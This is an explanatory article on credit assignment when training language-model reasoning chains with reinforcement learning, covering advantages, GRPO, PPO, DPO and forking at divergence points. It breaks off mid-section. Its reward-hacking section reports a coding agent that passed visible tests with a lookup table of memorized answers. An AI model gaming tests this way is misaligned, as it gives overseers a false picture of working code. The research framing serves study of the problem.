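# Can comparisons at divergence points localize credit to individual reasoning steps?

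## Reasoning chains, rewards and the credit assignment problem

A reasoning chain is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. It consists of steps (sentences, lines or separate thoughts), and each step consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on these chains. The model writes many chains, a verifier determines whether each final answer earns a reward, and training makes the rewarded chains more probable. The verifier is often an ordinary program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual set-up as a symbolic algebra package or proof checker for mathematics and unit tests for code.

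The model receives a single reward at the end of a reasoning chain, which can be very long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a competition mathematics exam. The credit assignment problem is to work out from that single reward which tokens helped and which did harm.

### What a wrong answer reveals

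Take a small case. Twenty-four pupils visit a museum. A ticket costs 6 dollars, the group gets 20 dollars off the total, and the school pays half of what remains. How much do the pupils pay together? The right answer is 62 dollars. A model writes:

1. The tickets cost 24 × 6 = 144 dollars.
2. After the discount, 144 − 20 = 134 dollars remain.
3. The school pays half, so the pupils pay 134 ÷ 2 = 67 dollars.
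4. The answer is 67.

The verifier returns 0, which shows only that there is an error somewhere in the chain. Step 1 is correct, step 2 contains the error, step 3 does sound arithmetic on the wrong number, and step 4 copies the result. A training algorithm that has only the 0 to work with makes all four steps less probable, including step 1.

Training can also reinforce incorrect steps. If the model had made a second error and written 134 ÷ 2 = 62, the verifier would have returned 1, and training would have reinforced both errors. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) separately measures the share of correct answers whose chain contains at least one incorrect step.

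Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step, traditionally through human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the supervision stopped at the first incorrect step. The museum chain would get a positive mark, then a negative one, and then nothing. For a wrong solution, both kinds of supervision show that a mistake exists, and process supervision also shows where it is. Uesato and colleagues instead asked annotators for the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect, so under their rule step 3 is also wrong, whether or not its arithmetic is sound.

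A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score the steps of new reasoning chains. Lightman and colleagues built a PRM that outputs the probability that each step is correct, and they multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution. They trained it on 800,000 human labels of steps from 75,000 solutions. Few projects can afford that many labels, which is a large part of why researchers try to infer step-level credit from outcomes alone.

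### Value, action-value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for the worth of a step, and it does not mention correctness. Write $a_t$ for step number $t$ and $s_t$ for the prefix before it, meaning the prompt plus everything the model has written up to that point. Let $R$ be the final reward, 1 or 0. Fix a continuation policy, which is the model, with its sampling settings, that finishes the response from a given prefix. Then

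$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s_t],\qquad Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s_t,a_t],\qquad A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t).$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the continuation policy might finish. $V$ is the value of the prefix, which for a 1-or-0 reward is the chance of ending up right from there. $Q$ is the action-value, the same chance once the model has taken the step. $A$ is the advantage of the step, the amount by which taking it changed the chance. As Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO*, adding a step to a text prefix yields the next prefix with no randomness. So $Q(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})$ for every step before the last, and the advantage is the value of the next prefix minus the value of the current one.

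With invented but plausible numbers, the museum chain looks like this:

| Text so far | Chance of a right answer | Advantage of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.60 | |
| After step 1 (144) | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| After step 2 (134) | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| After step 3 (67) | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| After step 4 (answer: 67) | 0 | −0.05 |

In any chain, the advantages add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, because the intermediate values cancel. Here the sum is −0.60.

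After the slip in step 2, the chance is 0.10 rather than zero because the model sometimes rereads its work and repairs it. A step's advantage doesn't always match its correctness. A false step has an advantage near zero if the model reliably repairs it, and a true step can have a strongly negative advantage if it leads into a dead end. On a set of competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps had little or no advantage over the one before. Human labels and advantages therefore measure different properties of a step, and any claim that one can replace the other has to account for the difference.

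### Three ways to turn a result into an update

Most training algorithms for reasoning push the probability of each token up or down in proportion to an estimate of its advantage, written $\hat A_t$, where $t$ now counts tokens. The objective that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) maximizes is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\Big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

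Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response with $|y|$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before token $t$. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the slightly older model that generated the response, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The clip, with a small $\varepsilon$, removes the incentive to move any probability very far in one update. The objective does not specify how to compute $\hat A_t$.

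Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from a comparison of whole responses. The model writes $G$ responses to one prompt, the verifier returns rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and every token $t$ of response $i$ gets the same score:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

GRPO averages the clipped objective over the group and subtracts $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose three of five museum responses are right. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each token of a right response gets an advantage of +0.82 and each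 token of a wrong one gets −1.22, including the correct multiplication in step 1.

GRPO still works because uniform credit is right on average, though very noisy in any single case. Responses that begin with step 1 are correct 70% of the time. Without the division by the standard deviation, step 1 gets +0.4 when the response is correct and −0.6 when it is not. The average is 0.28 − 0.18 = +0.10, exactly the step's advantage, with noise of about 0.46. For later steps, the average differs from the advantage by an amount that depends only on the prefix, which does not bias the update. Better credit assignment therefore mostly reduces noise, which matters more as chains grow. Zhang judges uniform credit serviceable for a single reasoning response but poor for agents that act over tens of turns.

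PPO in its standard form tries to learn the middle column of the table above. A second network, the value network $\hat V_\phi$, reads each prefix and predicts the final reward. Its training minimizes the squared error

$$L_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t}\tfrac12\big(\hat V_\phi(s_t)-R\big)^2\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\phi$ the network's parameters. The simplest estimate of the advantage is then the difference between neighbouring predictions, and practical versions blend such differences over several tokens. With an accurate network, the slip in step 2 would stand out at once. But the network is usually about as large as the model itself, and *DeepSeekMath* gives that cost as a reason for dropping it, along with the difficulty of learning accurate values at every token from a reward on the last one. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the predictions on mathematics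 problems and found that, when it came to ranking alternative next steps, value networks barely beat guessing. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from pairs of responses, one marked better. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards $r$:

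$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. One could fit a reward model to the pairs and then run PPO against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both stages. If a model $\pi^*$ maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times its KL distance from the reference model, then the reward of a response $y$ is $\beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. In the gap between two responses to one prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the models can compute, and fitting it to the pairs gives the loss

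$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad \ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

$\mathbb{E}_D$ averages over a collection $D$ of response pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response to the prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the other. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, usually the model before preference training. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi_\theta$ closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The term $\ell_\theta(y)$ is how much training has changed the log-probability of a response $y$. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a single weight for the whole pair that is largest when the model still ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO on full responses, like GRPO, therefore doesn't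 identify which steps deserve credit. If a shared prefix replaces the prompt $x$, the two responses become a step-level preference pair, and the tokens they share drop out of the loss.

### Forks, and what "localized" can mean

A trainer can go back to the middle of a chain by feeding the model a prefix it has already written and having it write another continuation. Kazemnejad and colleagues base their method on this. A divergence point, or fork, is the position at which two responses with the same prefix first differ. Each alternative step there, together with what follows it, is a branch.

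```
Prompt
└── Step 1: 24 × 6 = 144
    ├── Branch A: 144 − 20 = 124   finished 10 times, 9 right
    └── Branch B: 144 − 20 = 134   finished 10 times, 1 right
```

Both branches share step 1, so step 1 cannot explain the difference between 9 and 1. If the model takes branch A three times out of four, the value of the shared prefix is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, as in the table, and the advantages are +0.20 for A's subtraction and −0.60 for B's. This calculation requires no human labels or value network.

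Papers that call such credit "localized" mean at least three different things by it, and their results are not interchangeable.

- **Everything after the fork.** The whole of branch B, with its halving and its final line, shares the low score. This is the natural reading when each branch has a single finish, since a lone failure could have come from any later step.
- **The first step after the fork.** Only the line "144 − 20 = 134" gets the score. That takes several finishes per branch, so that luck in the later steps averages out. Kazemnejad and colleagues work at this level, with one advantage per step that all its tokens share.
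- **A single token.** In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, the two lines are identical up to "144 − 20 = 1" and part at the next digit, 2 against 3. Token-level credit goes to that digit alone.

A method can compare reasoning chains at the point where they diverge and still spread the resulting credit over thousands of tokens. Evaluating any claim about localized credit therefore starts with checking which tokens the update applies to.

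### Reward hacking

All of this credit comes from a verifier, and verifiers are imperfect. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving its intended purpose. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build large programs against a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. One agent, asked for a compiler, succeeded on the visible tests with a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the test inputs and returned memorized results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this kind of exploit the only failure mode left once a deterministic verifier replaces a learned reward model, which is true in a limited sense, but that one mode includes many kinds of exploits.

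Comparing branches at a fork does not by itself close the loophole. Suppose one branch starts the lookup table and the other starts a genuine compiler that runs out of time. The comparison favours the table and reinforces the step where the cheating began. But if some check catches the cheat, the comparison could instead penalise that step and spare the legitimate work around it.

The two open questions are whether credit from comparisons at divergence points is as good a training signal as labels on individual steps, and whether localizing the reward reduces reward hacking.

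## What a comparison from a shared prefix measures

Suppose a model can continue the prefix $s$ with step $a$ or step $b$, and one continuation policy then finishes every response. The credit that a fork yields is the difference in expected final reward between the two steps:

$$\Delta(a,b\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=A(s,a)-A(s,b).$$

The value of the prefix cancels because both branches start from it. The two museum branches had 9 and 1 right answers out of ten each, so the estimate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

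Zhang gives a more general definition that forces every choice into the open. Let $a$ be the step the model took and $a'$ an alternative drawn from a declared reference distribution $q$. Let $z$ be the complete state just before the step, and let $\rho$ be the protocol for everything afterwards: the continuation policy, the length limit, the verifier and the handling of randomness. With $R^{a}$ for the final reward of a run that takes $a$, the credit is

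$$\Delta(q;\rho)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^{a}-R^{a'}\mid \text{same } z,\ a'\sim q,\ \rho\big].$$

The result depends on the choice of reference $q$. The formula gives the gap between the branches if $q$ always returns the other branch, and the advantage of $a$ if $q$ is the model's own distribution over next steps. Papers call both quantities credit, but in the example below one is twice the other.

### A slip that the model often repairs

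Take a problem in which the model must count the whole numbers from 17 to 58 and then use the count in several harder steps. At the fork it writes one of two lines:

- Step A: "There are 58 − 17 + 1 = 42 numbers." This is correct.
- Step B: "There are 58 − 17 = 41 numbers." This is one short.

From the shared prefix, the model takes step A half the time and step B half the time. After step A, it reaches the right answer only 60% of the time because the later steps are hard. After step B, which contains an error, it still reaches the right answer 40% of the time because it often corrects the error. The value of the prefix is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Step A therefore has an advantage of +0.1 and step B has an advantage of −0.1, a gap of 0.2.

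The size of that gap depends on the model. Say it repairs the slip with some probability $r$, does as well afterwards as if it had never slipped, and fails whenever it misses it. Success after step B is then $0.6r$, and a rate of 40% means that $r$ is two thirds. Now vary the model and leave the two lines alone:

| Model | Success after A | Success after B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
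| As described | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Never repairs the slip | 0.60 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Repairs it nine times in ten | 0.60 | 0.54 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Always repairs it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs it two times in three, better at the later steps | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| As described, but takes A nine times in ten | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.02 | −0.18 |

Step B is equally false in every row, but how much it harms the model's performance varies. The gap between steps A and B is smaller for a model that is better at repairing the error and larger for one that is better at the later steps, so using a "stronger model" could increase or decrease the difference in credit. In the last row the gap is still 0.2, but the advantages have shifted because the model now takes step A by default.

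The sign can also disagree with correctness, since a correct step may lead to a dead end. This is a problem if the goal is to detect errors, but not if it is to get more right answers from the current model.

In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) cut mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, into 30,000 steps and estimated the value before and after each one from 128 continuations to measure its advantage. The estimated advantage was negative for 32.6% of the steps in chains that ended in a right answer and positive for 30.2% of the steps in chains that ended in a wrong one. Much of this is sampling noise, because at 128 continuations a difference between two success rates near one half has a standard error of about 0.06, and the average advantages were only +0.032 and −0.021, respectively. But some mixture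 of positive and negative advantages must appear even with perfect measurement. In the counting example, 40% of the successful chains pass through step B and 40% of the failed ones pass through step A.

He and Li also replaced each step with one written by a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and had the small model finish from there. In chains that had failed, the replacement raised the chance of success by 0.064 on average. In chains that had succeeded, it added only 0.007, less than the +0.032 of the small model's own steps. Selection explains some of this gap, since successful chains tend to contain steps that went better than usual, while the replacements were not selected this way. In the counting example, selection alone gives the steps in successful chains an average advantage of +0.02. Even so, steps written by the larger model were not much more useful to the small model in those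 chains. In the same chains, the probability the larger model assigned to a step correlated slightly negatively with the step's advantage, at −0.10.

### When the paired difference is unbiased

Zhang proves that the average difference between paired branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta(q;\rho)$ under these conditions:

- The experimenter draws the states and steps from the distribution that the claim is about, and restores the same effective state before running each branch.
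- Both steps are possible in that state and mean the same thing in both runs.
- Both branches then follow the same continuation policy, length limit, verifier and noise protocol.

Using the same random seeds in both branches, or fresh ones, affects only the variance.

These conditions are easy to break by accident. For example, a pipeline can save compute by reusing a response the model has already written as one branch and generating only the other. If training has updated the model in between, different continuation policies have completed the two branches, and the difference in outcomes mixes the effect of the step with the effect of the update. The comparison is also confounded if one branch gets a larger token budget, or if the pipeline drops branches that ran out of time.

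For a self-contained mathematics problem, restoring the state mostly means feeding the prefix back in. Zhang nevertheless distinguishes this from resuming the exact state of the decoder, which includes cached intermediate results and the state of the random sampler. Matteson (2026), cited by Zhang, shows that feeding text back in can itself add noise to token-level credit. An easy check is to run nominally identical branches against each other and report how much their results differ. Any credit smaller than that difference is not very informative.

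With agents that use tools, however, the transcript may omit something that determines the outcome. The following invented case illustrates Zhang's abstract counterexample. An agent's transcript is identical in every run until the agent either reuses a test database or rebuilds it. The database is full half the time and empty half the time, but the transcript doesn't show which. A script outside the transcript checks the database and makes the agent reuse it if it is full and rebuild it if it is empty, so every run succeeds.

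Two different worlds fit these logs. The table gives the result of each action in each, with an asterisk on the results that the logs contain:

| Database | World 1, reuse | World 1, rebuild | World 2, reuse | World 2, rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | success* | failure | success* | success |
| Empty | success | success* | failure | success* |
| Success rate | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

In world 1 reusing is better than rebuilding by one half, and in world 2 it is worse by one half. Both worlds produce the same logs, with "reuse, success" for half the runs and "rebuild, success" for the other half. So no method that uses only the text, the action and the reward can determine even the sign of the credit, however many logs it has. Running both actions on restored copies of the databases would show which action is better.

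Logged responses can support a comparison if two assumptions hold. Given the shared prefix, the choice of step must be unrelated to how either step would have turned out (exchangeability), and each step must have had some chance of occurring (positivity). A reasoning model that samples its next step from the prefix alone satisfies exchangeability by construction. Two logged responses that share a prefix can then be compared as if they had been deliberately forked from it, as long as nobody has filtered them by outcome.

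Zhang accordingly ranks the evidence for credit from strongest to weakest: reruns from a restored state, logged comparisons under the two assumptions, counterfactuals from a model of the environment, and predictive scores such as those of a PRM. A predictive score may work well for training a model, but it doesn't support the claim that a step caused the result.

### Advantage or action-value as a step reward

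With estimates of $Q$ and $V$, a trainer could use either the action-value $Q$ or the advantage $Q - V$ as the reward for each step in reinforcement learning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantage function of any policy works for this purpose and that a $Q$-function can fail.

The argument for the advantage takes two lines. Let $\mu$ be the continuation policy behind the estimates and $\pi$ any policy that training might produce. As in the museum chain, the advantages $A^\mu$ add up to $R-V^\mu(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the prompt. Averaging over chains that $\pi$ writes gives

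$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu),$$

where $J$ is the expected final reward and $J_{A^\mu}$ is the expected sum of advantages. This is the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 and which also holds when actions have random effects. The term $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$. Whichever policy collects the most advantage therefore also earns the most reward, even if $\mu$ is a poor solver.

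Real advantage estimates contain errors, and Jia and colleagues prove a bound on the true reward lost as a result. Suppose the estimates have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the training data, and the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best one for those estimates. The loss in true reward is then at most $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a step more often than it appears in the data. With text, $C$ can be enormous, because every prefix is a separate state and a changed model soon writes prefixes that are not in the data.

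For the $Q$-function, Jia and colleagues build a problem with two decisions. The learner first goes left or right, then finishes well or badly. The policy $\mu$ goes left and finishes badly on either side. Under $\mu$, going left has a $Q$ of 0 and going right a $Q$ of ½. The four possible paths come out as follows:

| Path | True reward | Sum of $Q$ | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, finish well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
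| Left, finish badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, finish well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, finish badly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of $Q$ goes right and finishes well, but gives up a third of the attainable reward. Summing $Q$ counts the same future success again at every step. In the counting problem, a model that has taken step A could write "Let me restate the problem" and still have a 60% chance of succeeding. Each such sentence earns another 0.6 if the reward is $Q$, but nothing if it is the advantage. Using $Q$ or the advantage makes no difference when comparing branches within a single fork, because the two differ by the same amount on both branches.

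Localized credit can favour the wrong choice. In the table, the best path goes left, but updating the first decision on its own advantage alone favours going right. That advantage is 0 for left and ½ for right, because $\mu$ would finish badly after going left. The advantages summed along each path still rank the best path first, but only because finishing well on the left adds +1 later.

This limit on the theorem is general. The sum of $\mu$'s advantages from step $t$ to the end of a chain is $R-V^\mu(s_t)$, the ordinary final reward minus a baseline. So the guarantee for an arbitrary $\mu$ applies when each step is credited with its own advantage plus those of all later steps, which largely removes the localization. Crediting each step with only its own advantage is sound when the continuation policy is the model in training, and the trainer has to re-estimate the advantages as the model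 changes. In Jia and colleagues' problem, one round of re-estimation is enough, because once the learner finishes well on both sides, going left has a $Q$ of 1 and going right has a $Q$ of 2/3.

### The same average update with less noise

When the continuation policy is the model in training, a stronger statement holds. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies the final reward by the direction that makes each step more probable, $g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. Replacing the reward by the step's true advantage leaves the expected update unchanged:

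$$\mathbb{E}[g_t R]=\mathbb{E}[g_t\,Q(s_t,a_t)]=\mathbb{E}[g_t\,A(s_t,a_t)].$$

The first equality averages over everything that might happen after the step. Once the prefix and the step are given, $g_t$ is fixed, and the average of $R$ is $Q$ by definition. The second equality subtracts $V(s_t)$, which is the same for every step the model could take from that prefix. The subtracted term vanishes because the probabilities of all possible steps add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

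$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The counting example shows what this does to the noise. Let the only parameter be the log-odds of step A against step B. At even odds $g$ is +0.5 for step A and −0.5 for step B, and one sampled response gives these updates:

| Weight on the step | Average update | Standard deviation |
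|---|---|---|
| Final reward $R$ | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| $R-V$ | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| $Q$ | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Advantage | 0.05 | 0 |

With the true advantage, every sample gives the same update. Taking step A raises the log-odds of A by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and taking step B raises them by −0.5 × −0.1 = 0.05. The variance is zero here because the two steps are equally likely. In general, some noise remains from which step the model happened to take.

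The table also explains why $Q$ is harmless here, which seems to conflict with Jia and colleagues. $Q$ gives the right average update when it weights its own step, but it does harm when it is used as a reward that the algorithm adds up over the chain. Anyone who builds such a signal should check whether the training code uses it as a weight or as a summed reward.

Replacing $R$ by $Q$ never adds noise to a single step's update, because it only averages out the randomness of later steps. Subtracting $V$ usually reduces the noise further, but it can also increase it. Suppose step A always succeeds, step B always fails, and the model takes step A nine times in ten. Later steps then add no randomness, and the standard deviation of the update is 0.03 with the plain reward and 0.24 with the advantage, because the rare visits to step B now produce a large correction. These results are for the true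 advantage, and estimating it from a few continuations adds sampling error.

### Pairs that a person or a model judges

Many tasks have no verifier to grade the finished branches, but a person or another model can read two continuations of the same prefix and pick the better one. What the choice measures depends on how the judge decides.

Most work on learning from human feedback assumes that the judge adds up the reward inside each excerpt and tends to prefer the larger sum. For a reasoning chain with a single reward at the end, two unfinished excerpts both contain a reward of zero, and the assumption predicts a coin flip even between step A and step B. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far an excerpt $\sigma$ falls short of the best possible decisions:

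$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

The stars mark values under an optimal policy. If actions have no random effects, the sum equals the value at the start of the excerpt, minus the reward inside it, minus the value at its end. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) explains that the starting value cancels when both excerpts start from the same state. Only the rewards and the values at the two end points remain. A shared prefix thus removes the starting value from a judged comparison, just as it does from a comparison of success rates. If both excerpts also run to the final answer, regret and summed reward predict the same preferences, so the choice between the two models matters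 only for unfinished branches.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a driving game on a grid. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions learned with the regret model led to better driving. But a grid game is very different from a mathematical proof, and they note that the regret model assumes a judge who can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when the judge lacks expertise.

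A further difficulty is that the definition uses an optimal policy, and an optimal solver would repair step B every time. Its chance of success is 1 after either step, so both steps have zero regret, and a judge who compared them only by regret would have no preference. A judge who picks step A must be using another criterion, perhaps correctness or an ordinary solver's chance of success. A judged pair therefore doesn't reveal the gap in a particular model's chance of success unless the judge has a good idea of how that model would continue.

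Instructions also affect people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues brought choices close to an intended model by showing people the regret or reward figures, or by training them to use one of them. When people had to apply the training to a new game, it failed for one of the models. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases, and that experiment had just nine people per condition after the researchers discarded the data of 33 of the 60 participants. Still, the result is a reason to choose the question carefully. Here, step A is the answer to both "Which step is correct?" and "Which step is more likely to end in a right answer?", but the answers can differ when a true step leads into a dead end.

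*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) turns the regret model into a method for training policies. It uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy earns a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its choices random. In that setting the optimal advantage is a scaled log-probability, $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Substituting it into the preference model leaves an expression in the policy alone, so the trainer can fit the policy to the preferences without learning a reward or value network. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each excerpt is one action and both excerpts start from the same state. If each action is a whole reasoning step, this special case describes a step-level preference pair.

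DPO replaces the randomness bonus with a penalty for leaving the reference model, which removes the difficulty with the perfect solver. The optimal value after a step becomes $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}]$, an average over how the reference model would finish. If the 60% and 40% in the counting example are the reference model's success rates, then at $\beta=1$ the values are 0.71 and 0.52, a gap of 0.19. As the penalty gets stronger, the gap approaches 0.2, the ordinary difference in success rates when the reference model finishes the solution. The gap shrinks toward zero as the penalty weakens, as it would for a solver that always repairs the slip.

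A trainer may also get the judge's rule wrong. If people compare excerpts by regret but the trainer assumes they compare summed reward, the trainer learns an optimal advantage function and treats it as a reward function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences. By Jia and colleagues' lemma, a policy that maximizes the exact sum of these advantages also maximizes the true reward, so training may still succeed in principle despite the mistake.

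### Older forms of the comparison

Reinforcement learning researchers compared actions by running rollouts from the same state long before anyone applied the idea to language models. In approximate policy iteration, the learner sets a simulator to a sampled state, tries each action, and completes several runs per action under its current policy. It then trains a classifier to choose the action that did best. The basic method discards a state unless one action beats all the others by a statistically significant margin. A preference-based version keeps every clear result between two actions, even when both are mediocre, so it gets more training data from the same rollouts. It can also use win counts when outcomes have no natural numerical reward.

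Difference rewards compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if a default action had replaced the actual one. In Zhang's formula, this means the reference $q$ always returns that default. But a reasoning step has no obvious default. Deleting the step leaves later lines that refer to a result the chain no longer contains, so an alternative the model might have written is the more natural reference.

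*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) works backwards from the outcome. It estimates how probable it is that the agent took a given action, now that the outcome is known. For a reward of 1 or 0, Bayes' rule connects this probability to the action-value:

$$Q(s,a)=V(s)\,\frac{P(a\mid s,R=1)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

In the counting example, step A occurs in 60% of the successful chains and the model takes it 50% of the time, so its action-value is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6, the same number that a fork would give. An action that is no more common among successes than among all runs gets no credit. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents this as the method's main attraction, because the method ignores actions that do not affect the chance of reaching a reward. Credit also does not depend on how long before the reward the action was taken. In one of the test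 tasks in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, which offers a shortcut to the goal, the earliest decision counts the most although it is the furthest from the reward.

Hindsight credit saves compute because it needs no second branch. But *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that the hindsight probabilities are usually unknown, so the learner has to estimate them. Long prefixes of a reasoning chain almost never recur in ordinary samples, so a network would have to predict these probabilities for text it has seen only once. A value network in PPO has much the same problem. Forking avoids this prediction by sampling more than one continuation from the same prefix, but generating the extra continuations takes more compute.

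## Choosing where to branch

A trainer can branch a chain at any step, but many forks are useless. If all the steps that the model might take are equally likely to end in a right answer, the continuations differ only by luck. What makes a fork informative is the spread of advantages among those steps:

$$S(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)^2.$$

At the museum fork, the model subtracts correctly three times out of four, and the spread is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12. Measuring the spread directly would take many continuations at every step, so trainers use methods that need less computation to guess where it is large.

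### A random step

The cheapest rule is to pick a step at random, delete it and everything after it, and generate new continuations from what remains. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, call their version Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO). For each prompt, the trainer does the following:

1. Sample whole responses until one fails, and set that one aside as the seed.
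2. Fill a base group of $G$ responses to the prompt, including any successes that came before the seed.
3. Pick one step of the seed uniformly at random, keep the steps before it, and sample $G$ continuations from that prefix.
4. Score each response against its own group with the GRPO formula, and update the model on both groups, skipping the tokens of the shared prefix.

Samanta and colleagues leave the seed out of the base group to keep its members independent samples, but this makes them dependent. Because the seed is the first failure, removing it biases the group toward successes. With $G=4$ and a true success rate of 50%, the expected share of correct answers in the group is about 62%. The update still points in the right direction, because GRPO compares successes with failures inside the group, but the group's success rate is no longer an unbiased estimate of the model's.

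Random resets usually miss the first error. In Samanta and colleagues' coding runs, chains averaged about 17 steps. If the first error in a chain of that length is in step 6, a random reset has a 1 in 17 chance of removing exactly that step and everything after it. In 11 cases out of 17, the reset comes later, so every new continuation builds on the error.

### Tokens where the model is uncertain

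The model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a trainer can look for uncertain positions with almost no extra computation. One measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Another is the surprisal of the token written, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is large when the model gave that token a low probability.

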